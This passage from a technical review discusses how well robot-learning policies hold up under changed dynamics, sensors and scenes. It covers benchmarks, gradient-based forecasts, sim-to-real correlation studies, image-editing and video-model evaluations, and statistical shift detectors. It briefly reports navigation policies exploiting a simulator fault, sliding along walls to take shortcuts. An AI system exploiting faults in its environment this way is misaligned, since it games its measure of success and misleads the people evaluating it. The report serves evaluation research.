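One result from Robust-Gymnasium shows why different kinds of change are hard to compare. A PPO policy for HalfCheetah scored 5,751 under normal conditions. Adding random noise of size 0.10 to its actions, which counts as a change in dynamics, lowered the score to 3,790, while adding the same noise to its observations lowered it to 901. The policy was more sensitive to observation noise at this setting, but 0.10 may be a much larger disturbance for a sensor than for a motor.

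The main experiment in RobustRLlib tested 14 robust algorithms and all six standard ones under 220 settings. Eight of the algorithms learned online, by interacting with a simulator, and the other twelve learned offline, from fixed data. Half of the settings were for the online algorithms and half were for the offline ones. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times from different random seeds, then froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per setting.

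All 220 settings change the dynamics, by the definitions in the first section, and none changes the starting state. Most alter gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction, and a few alter actions after the policy has chosen them.

Scores on each task are scaled so that 0 matches a low reference return, usually that of a random policy, and 100 matches a high one, such as an expert's. Chen and colleagues sorted the settings into four levels by how far they were from normal. Robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

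The levels are only roughly comparable between tasks. For the three walking and running bodies, the mildest level changes motor strength by 10%. For a robot arm that reaches for a target, the mildest level cuts motor strength by 60%, the third level cuts it by 90%, and the strongest level doubles it. The strongest level may well be easier to handle than the third.

There are no matched policies either. A score of 100 refers to the normal environment, so part of the decline at stronger levels may be unavoidable. Training matched policies would have been feasible for the online half. SAC took 1.6 hours to train on Walker2d, and at that speed, training five policies for each of the 110 settings would take about 880 hours.

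### How much of the lead comes from robustness

The lead of 5 to 10 points also overstates the benefit of the robust methods, because many of them build on strong standard algorithms. Chen and colleagues therefore compared robust methods with their own base algorithms where they could:

| Type of robust method | Lead over the average standard algorithm | Gain over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
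| Online, changes how the policy learns | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, disturbs the simulator | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changes how the policy learns | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, changes the training data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the clearest case, all three methods build on IQL, a strong offline algorithm, and most of their lead comes from IQL itself. Their gain of 2.5 points has a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9, so it may be zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets contain too little of the variation in the tests for offline methods to gain much.

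The online gains are larger, but unequal training may account for some of them. Two of the three methods in the first row are versions of ATLA, which trains a policy against an adversary that alters its observations. Chen and colleagues followed ATLA's published settings and gave it about 5 million training steps, compared with 2 million for the baseline PPO policies. The more successful version, ATLA-SA, also has a memory of 100 steps, which plain PPO lacks.

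### Whether a method's purpose predicts its strengths

Chen and colleagues next tested changes in observations, actions, dynamics and timing separately, using 44 settings on the hopper. Among the online methods, SAC with domain randomization, which is meant to handle changed dynamics, did best when the dynamics changed and when commands arrived late. ATLA-SA, which is designed for disturbed observations, did best when observations or actions were disturbed. The best offline method varied with the kind of change.

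Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target does not reliably predict where it will do best. Their results suggest that the target is still useful, because the methods that did best under changed dynamics in the main experiment were the online ones that disturb the simulator and the offline ones that model the dynamics, and both types target changed dynamics. A developer can reasonably use the target to decide what to try first, but cannot assume that a method will do well only on its target, or that the methods will rank the same on another robot as they did on the hopper.

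### Several changes at once

In real deployments, several conditions usually change at once. Chen and colleagues built two tests that combine changes, one for the hopper and one for an arm that pushes an object. They ran these tests on the strongest online method from the main experiment, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline method, RORL, which keeps a policy's choices similar in neighbouring states.

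Changed dynamics lowered scores the most in both tests. The second most harmful change for the hopper was delay, which lowered its score by about two thirds because a late correction can make it fall. For the pushing arm, it was moving the goal by 25 cm, which lowered the score by about a quarter. All the changes together lowered scores more than any single change, and both methods fell below half of their normal scores.

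The ranking of changes partly reflects how large each change was. In the pushing test, the masses of the arm's links varied from 0.03 to 32 times normal, and the damping of its joints from 0.02 to 1,800 times. The list of factors came from Peng and colleagues, who used far narrower ranges. The dynamics category also changed several physical parameters at once, while sensor noise was a single factor. The result is good evidence that these methods cannot handle very large changes in dynamics, but weaker evidence that changes in dynamics matter more than other changes of similar severity.

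### Larger robots

A success rate also doesn't show how a policy completes a task. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to open a drawer under dynamics outside the training ranges. PPO with domain randomization and SPiDR, a method that also limits unsafe behaviour, both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR kept joint strain within a set limit in 84% of episodes, while the PPO policy never did. This difference is unsurprising because only SPiDR was trained with the limit as a constraint. These tests used three training seeds instead of five.

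The last test used $\pi_{0.5}$, the vision-language-action model from the tests of starting poses. Chen and colleagues trained it further on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse, then varied eight conditions. At the strongest settings, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% when its camera images were blurred. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but barely affected performance, so the size of a change in the input is a poor predictor of how much performance drops.

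This result comes from one trained model on one task. The score measured how closely the arms followed the joint movements in a recorded demonstration. It can stay high when gravity changes, even if the robot drops the battery, because the motors can still hold the arms on course.

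## Predicting which changes will matter

Chen and colleagues found by testing that blur harmed their battery-handling robot's performance and that changes in brightness hardly did. A developer often has to judge which changes will do the most harm before running such tests, with only a trained policy, its simulator and little or no data from the place where the policy will run. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, divide this problem into ranking the changes by how much each one reduces performance and predicting the performance that remains. A ranking is enough to decide what data to collect next, but deciding whether a robot may work in a wet warehouse requires a prediction of its absolute performance there.

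### The slope of the return

The cheapest forecast uses a derivative. Let $\mu$ be a physical parameter, such as the friction of a floor. If $\mu$ changes by a small amount $\Delta$, the expected return changes by about $\Delta$ times its slope, $dJ/d\mu$. The slope follows from the exact identity for lost reward, with visits counted in training instead of deployment:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\mu} = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t) \sim P_\mu}\Big[ \sum_{s'} \frac{\partial P_\mu(s' \mid s_t,a_t)}{\partial \mu}\, V(s') \Big].$$

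Everything on the right describes the training environment, so the forecast needs no deployment data.

On the ledge, the return is $(1-p)^5$ and its slope is $-5(1-p)^4$, which is −4.80 at $p = 0.01$. If $p$ rises to 0.1, the forecast loss is $4.80 \times 0.09 = 0.432$, while the true loss is 0.361. The forecast is too high because it barely accounts for walkers who fall early and so cannot fall again. Adding the second-derivative term lowers the forecast to 0.354. The slope and the loss are both zero for slipperiness anywhere off the path.

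Ranking the changes requires the likely size of each one as well as its slope. Suppose a gate at the end of the ledge was always open in training but is locked with probability $q$ in deployment. The slope for $q$ is −0.951, a fifth of the slope for $p$. But if $q$ could reach 0.6 and $p$ only 0.1, the gate is the bigger danger, with a loss of 0.571. A simulator can supply the slopes, but someone who knows the deployment site has to supply the likely sizes.

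The expected return is linear in the starting-state distribution $P_0$, so a slope forecast is correct for a change of any size in $P_0$ if the values $V(s)$ are right.

The slope of regret at the training environment cannot be used to predict regret after a change. If a policy is optimal in its training environment, its regret there is zero. Regret is never negative, so this is its minimum, and a smooth regret curve has zero slope there. On the ledge, regret stays at zero until $p$ passes 0.044 and then climbs to 0.210 at $p = 0.1$, so a test at $p = 0.01$ would not reveal the later increase.

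A second-order forecast can sometimes do better. The second derivatives $H$ and $M$ in Shi and colleagues' correction for a changed opponent also give an estimate of the regret of leaving the policy alone:

$$\text{regret} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta\kappa)^2\, M^{\top} H^{-1} M.$$

This is positive or zero because $H$ is negative definite at a well-defined optimum. Like the correction, the estimate holds only for small, known changes with smooth effects.

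### Where slopes mislead

Falls and collisions often begin only when a change passes a threshold. Suppose a robot lifts its feet 30 mm and the kerbs in its simulator are 20 mm high. Raising the kerbs slightly doesn't change how often the robot trips, so the slope is zero. It stays zero until the kerbs reach 30 mm, when the robot trips on every one. A developer can find such a threshold by testing larger values, as Ma and colleagues did when they changed one parameter at a time until their four-legged robot's policy stopped working.

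Testing one parameter at a time misses interactions. If the ledge has a handrail that catches anyone who slips but gives way with probability $q$, each step ends in a fall with probability $pq$. In training, $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0$. Raising only $p$ to 0.1 causes no loss, and raising only $q$ to 1 causes a loss of 0.049, but making both changes causes a loss of 0.410. Checking every pair of the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomized would take 4,465 tests instead of 95, not counting combinations of three or more.

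A third error comes from the value estimates. The formula needs $V(s')$ for the states that become more likely after the change, which the policy may have seldom visited. A walker on the dry ledge falls in only 5% of episodes. If the learned value function gives a fall a value of 0.5 instead of 0, the slope shrinks from −4.80 to −2.35 and the forecast loss from 0.432 to 0.212. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent also overestimated values. Running the policy from those states in the simulator avoids the problem, as long as the simulator accurately reproduces what happens next.

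### Whether simulator scores carry over to robots

Rerunning a policy in an altered simulator accounts for thresholds and for interactions among the changes tested together. But the forecast then depends on the simulator's accuracy, so researchers have compared simulated scores with real ones.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room in three arrangements of obstacles and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. They then ran nine navigation policies, all trained in Habitat, both in the simulator and on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, using the same starting positions, headings and goals. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

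With the simulator settings of a 2019 competition, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. The main cause was a fault in the simulated dynamics. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts, whereas the real robot stopped on contact.

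Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, which raised the correlation to 0.844. On a measure that also counts the length of the route, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. But they chose this setting by searching 22 combinations of sliding and simulated movement noise for the best match with the real results of the same nine policies, so 0.844 measures how well a simulator can fit results that are already known. Even ignoring the search, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.41 to 0.97 because there are only nine policies.

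Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, worked with robot arms and with policies trained on real data. Their simulator, SIMPLER, pastes photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects, and they tuned the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until replayed actions produced the recorded movements. They also proposed a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation. For $N$ policies with real success rates $R_i$, it is

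$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\big].$$

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 60% and 55% of real trials. A simulator that swaps the last two scores 0.033, and one that swaps the first two scores 0.2. Ordinary rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the first mistake hardly matters. The usual Pearson correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also describes this problem.

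Averaged over three tasks and six policies, success in SIMPLER's simulations had a Pearson correlation of 0.924 with real success and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.056. Predicting real success from how closely a policy imitates recorded demonstrations did worse, with a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

Newer simulators show similar correlations between simulated and real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.96 across 752 real picking tasks, and positive but less certain correlations for opening and closing things. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies at several levels of difficulty. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation is 0.96 for general manipulation tasks but 0.74 across all tasks. One policy in that study put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but it used different motions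 in simulation than in reality. Scores that are similar before a change, such as a switch to a heavier spoon, may therefore differ after it if the change affects only one of the motions.

These correlations are not enough to forecast which changes will matter, for two reasons. First, a developer wants to know how one policy will perform under different conditions, but most of the correlations compare different policies under the same conditions. A simulator could rank six policies correctly and still be wrong about whether ice or a heavy load is worse for the best of them. Second, much of the strongest evidence comes from policies trained on real data, which could not have learned to exploit the simulator's faults. Kadian and colleagues' policies could have, as could any policy trained in the same simulator that later scores it.

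### Ranking changes for a single policy

Li and colleagues also compared simulated and real results for two versions of a policy called RT-1, one trained with artificially varied images and one without, when five features of the scene were changed. The real results come from an earlier study by Annie Xie and colleagues. The table shows how far each change moved the success rate, in percentage points.

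| Change | Plain policy, simulated | Plain policy, real | Varied-image policy, simulated | Varied-image policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Extra objects | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera angle | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

For the plain policy, the simulator put all five changes in the right order, but it badly underestimated the effect of table texture, which would matter to anyone relying on the absolute figures. The ranking is also by size of effect, whether good or bad, so it is not strictly a ranking by harm. Every simulated lighting change, for example, raised the plain policy's success rate.

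In a stricter test, Li and colleagues made their forecast before running the real trials. Simulated trials suggested that a policy called Octo-Base depended heavily on the colour of the robot's arm and that another, RT-1-X, depended on it less. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to 0%, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. Octo-Base lost a larger share of its successes, as forecast, but the two drops were similar in percentage points.

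All of these changes affect only the camera images. Li and colleagues also varied the physics, but only inside the simulator. They changed the mass of an empty drink can from 10 to 80 grams, the grip of the robot's fingers and the friction of a drawer. Success rates moved by at most 15%, and the simulated ranking of policies still matched the real one well. This is some evidence that these errors in the simulated physics are harmless when scoring policies on these tasks. However, nobody added weight to the real can or stiffened the real drawer to test whether the simulator would predict the effect.

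### Forecasts from edited photographs

Majumdar and colleagues' method, RoboART, needs no physics simulator. It works with photographs of ordinary scenes from the start of an episode:

1. Ask an image-editing model to change each photograph, for example by making the table blue or adding a person. A second model discards edits that do not match the request.
2. Pass the edited photographs through the policy's own network and measure how far its internal representation of each one lies from those of familiar scenes.
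3. Flag the photographs that lie beyond a threshold, and predict a success rate of 1 minus the flagged fraction.

The threshold depends on how often the policy normally succeeds. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold is set so that about 35% of ordinary photographs exceed it. Using the policy's own representation helps the method ignore differences that the policy ignores.

The test used two policies for picking up objects, both with a normal success rate of about 65%, and twelve changes: three colours of light, three colours of table, four extra objects, a person standing close by and a different table height. Each policy made at least 20 real attempts under each change. The results would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, even though that policy had been trained on more than 3,000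 demonstrations with objects in many positions. The person made almost no difference. RoboART predicted both results.

Over all twelve changes, the predicted and real rankings had a correlation of 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The predicted success rates were off by 0.10 and 0.19 on average. Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly what chance would produce with 20 trials. Chance alone would give an average error of at most about 0.09, so their description fits the first policy, but the second policy's error is about twice that.

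They then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst RoboART forecasts for the first policy, and trained that policy further on them. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under light and table colours that the new data did not include. Data from three conditions picked at random might have helped too, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from using the forecasts to choose conditions.

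RoboART cannot detect a change in dynamics that doesn't alter the image. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object whose mass changes but whose appearance does not. The edited photograph would be identical to the original, so the predicted loss would be zero. The method would likewise predict no loss from a wet ledge that looks dry. If the ledge glistens, the method may predict a loss, but only because of the shine, which indicates little about how often anyone will slip.

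### Rehearsing in a video model

RoboART assesses a scene from its first moment, whereas *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) simulates the policy acting. The Google DeepMind team further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot data, so that it predicts what the robot's four cameras will show after a given sequence of arm positions. The policy receives the predicted images and chooses its next movements, Veo predicts the result, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then judge whether the simulated attempt succeeded.

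To test a change, the researchers edited the overhead photograph of a scene, had another version of Veo generate the other three views, and started the loop from those four images. They tried coloured cloths on the table, small and large soft toys as distractions, and unfamiliar objects to pick up. They then rebuilt the same scenes in reality. Their experiments as a whole included more than 1,600 real trials.

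For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloths more and the unfamiliar objects most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the Pearson correlation was 0.86, but with so few conditions, the correlation's 95% confidence interval includes zero. The predicted success rates were always lower than the real ones, so the model was more useful for ranking than for predicting absolute success rates.

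The imagined attempts also showed why the policy failed. For instance, when told to pick up an unfamiliar brush, it reached for a familiar banana. In another imagined scene, the policy closed a laptop without first removing scissors from it, and the real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scene with props.

A video model learns physics only from its training videos. It has no setting for friction or motor strength, and none of the four changes tested involved dynamics. The model already handled contact with small objects poorly. In one example, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one. The effect of a wet floor or a worn joint on a robot depends on the details of contact, so success with cloths and toys is little reason to trust the model to predict it.

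### Detecting harm after a few attempts

If forecasts are unreliable, a developer can check whether the policy is doing worse in its first deployment episodes. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that responds only to changes that raise the policy's expected cost, with each episode's cost between 0 and 1. A new wall colour that doesn't affect a drone's flight should not set it off.

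Training produces both a policy and an upper bound $\bar C$ on its expected cost in the training environment, which holds with probability $1-\delta$. This bound allows for intrinsic error, so a higher expected cost in deployment must be external error. After $n$ deployment episodes with an average cost of $\hat C$, the detector calculates

$$\hat C - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} - \bar C$$

and reports a harmful change if the result is positive. The chance of a false alarm is at most $\delta + \delta'$. A matching test can declare that the policy is doing no worse than in training, and when neither test is conclusive the answer is "unknown".

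For a robot arm trained in simulation to pick up mugs, $\bar C$ was 0.1. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. They also tested changed starting states by placing mugs over increasingly wide areas. With ten attempts per test, the detector raised an alarm at ranges of 0.4 and 0.5 metres in simulation, but only at 0.5 metres on the real arm. A second set of experiments tested a drone with more crowded obstacles and with wind, which changes the dynamics. Unlike this detector, two standard detectors of unusual inputs also reacted to changes that did not affect the drone's task.

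Small losses take many more episodes to detect than large ones. A detector with a false-alarm limit of 5% and the mug policy's bound would need about 160 attempts to detect a rise in the failure rate to 20%. On the wet ledge, where 41% of crossings end in a fall, the same detector would need about 17 crossings, including about seven falls.

The table shows how far these experiments went beyond pictures.

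| Study | Changed starting states | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | None | An accidental fault in the simulator |
| Li and colleagues | None | Mass and friction, in simulation only |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Table height | None |
| Choromanski and colleagues | New objects | None |
| Farid and colleagues | Wider placement of mugs, bowls, more obstacles | Wind |

A tablecloth that is there from the start is also part of the starting state under Wibowo and colleagues' definitions. The table leaves out such cases because they change how the scene looks but not the physical task.

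### Whether the problem is tractable

Several findings give reason for optimism about predicting which changes will matter. A few factors often account for most of the harm. In Xie and colleagues' real trials, the camera angle mattered far more than background, lighting or extra objects for both policies. Weaknesses also seem to share causes, since new data from three bad conditions helped Majumdar and colleagues' policy in several others. Physical reasoning can sometimes narrow the list. For example, bodies that settle safely after a drop should be less sensitive to their starting pose, although this explained Reda and colleagues' results for HalfCheetah better than those for Ant. Simulated rankings have also mostly matched real ones where researchers have compared them.

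The main reason to doubt these forecasts is that each covers only the changes someone thought to list. RoboART, for example, can't assess the effect of a blue table until someone suggests one. Kadian and colleagues added sliding to the settings they searched only after investigating why their simulator had predicted reality so badly, and Tan and colleagues' first simulator of Minitaur had its delay set to zero. A ranking of mass, friction and damping would have missed both sliding and delay. Training makes this problem worse because it rewards a policy for finding errors that its developers have not noticed.

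Rankings can also differ between policies. Majumdar and colleagues' two policies learned the same task from the same kind of data, yet one was more vulnerable than the other to blue light and a changed table height. A list of harmful changes made for one policy may therefore no longer hold after retraining.

Even after something has gone wrong, it can be hard to tell what changed. If walkers on the ledge start falling more often, the floor may be wetter, a sensor may be reporting the edge in the wrong place, or new hardware may be rounding the policy's outputs. All three can produce the same record of falls, but they need different repairs. Wibowo and colleagues knew the source of each shift in their experiments because they had introduced it. They describe finding an unknown source from interaction data as a separate inverse problem and leave it open.

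He and Xu, whose survey covers work up to November 2026, likewise list predicting transferability among the open problems of robot learning, along with checking the physics of world models. They discuss a well-known bound from the theory of classification, which limits a predictor's error $\varepsilon_T$ in a new domain:

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d + \lambda^*.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ is the error in the original domain, $d$ measures how much the two domains differ in ways the available predictors can detect, and $\lambda^*$ is the lowest total error any single predictor could have across both. He and Xu use these terms to diagnose failures, but warn that for robots the terms are not a "computable transferability score". The bound assumes that a predictor's mistakes do not affect its later inputs, but a robot that turns the wrong way sees a different scene from then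 on. $\lambda^*$ also depends on errors in the new domain, which the developer does not know.

Ranking a given list of visual changes by their effect looks feasible, at least for policies trained on real data. For changed dynamics, very few studies have compared a forecast with a real outcome, and the forecast failed in the clearest comparison, Kadian and colleagues' first.

### What a successful predictor would have to show

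In a convincing test, researchers would record their predictions before running the robot. They would then try changes such as added loads, worn joints, slippery floors and new starting poses, in sizes that the robot's users consider plausible. People outside the project would choose some of these changes, because success on the developers' own list would not show that the predictor works on other changes. The test would also combine changes, since separate trials would miss failures that occur only when changes happen together.

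The predictor should outperform simple baselines, such as ranking changes by their physical size or by how much they harmed earlier policies on the same robot. If ranking by past harm worked just as well, the developer would not need to analyse the new policy. Matched policies would show which of the predicted losses a better policy could avoid. A false alarm wastes some testing, but a dangerous change ranked near the bottom of the list may go untested, so the results should report separately how much harm came from changes that the predictor had rated safe.

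All this takes many more real trials than the existing studies used. With 20 attempts per condition, an experiment can reliably distinguish two success rates only if they differ by about 40 percentage points. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 380 attempts per condition. At LoCoBot's six minutes per run, that is 38 hours of robot time for every change on the list. Other laboratories would then have to repeat the result. He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer and found 15 that both isolated the effect of what was transferred and reported how much the results varied. They found no independent replication of any of the 185.
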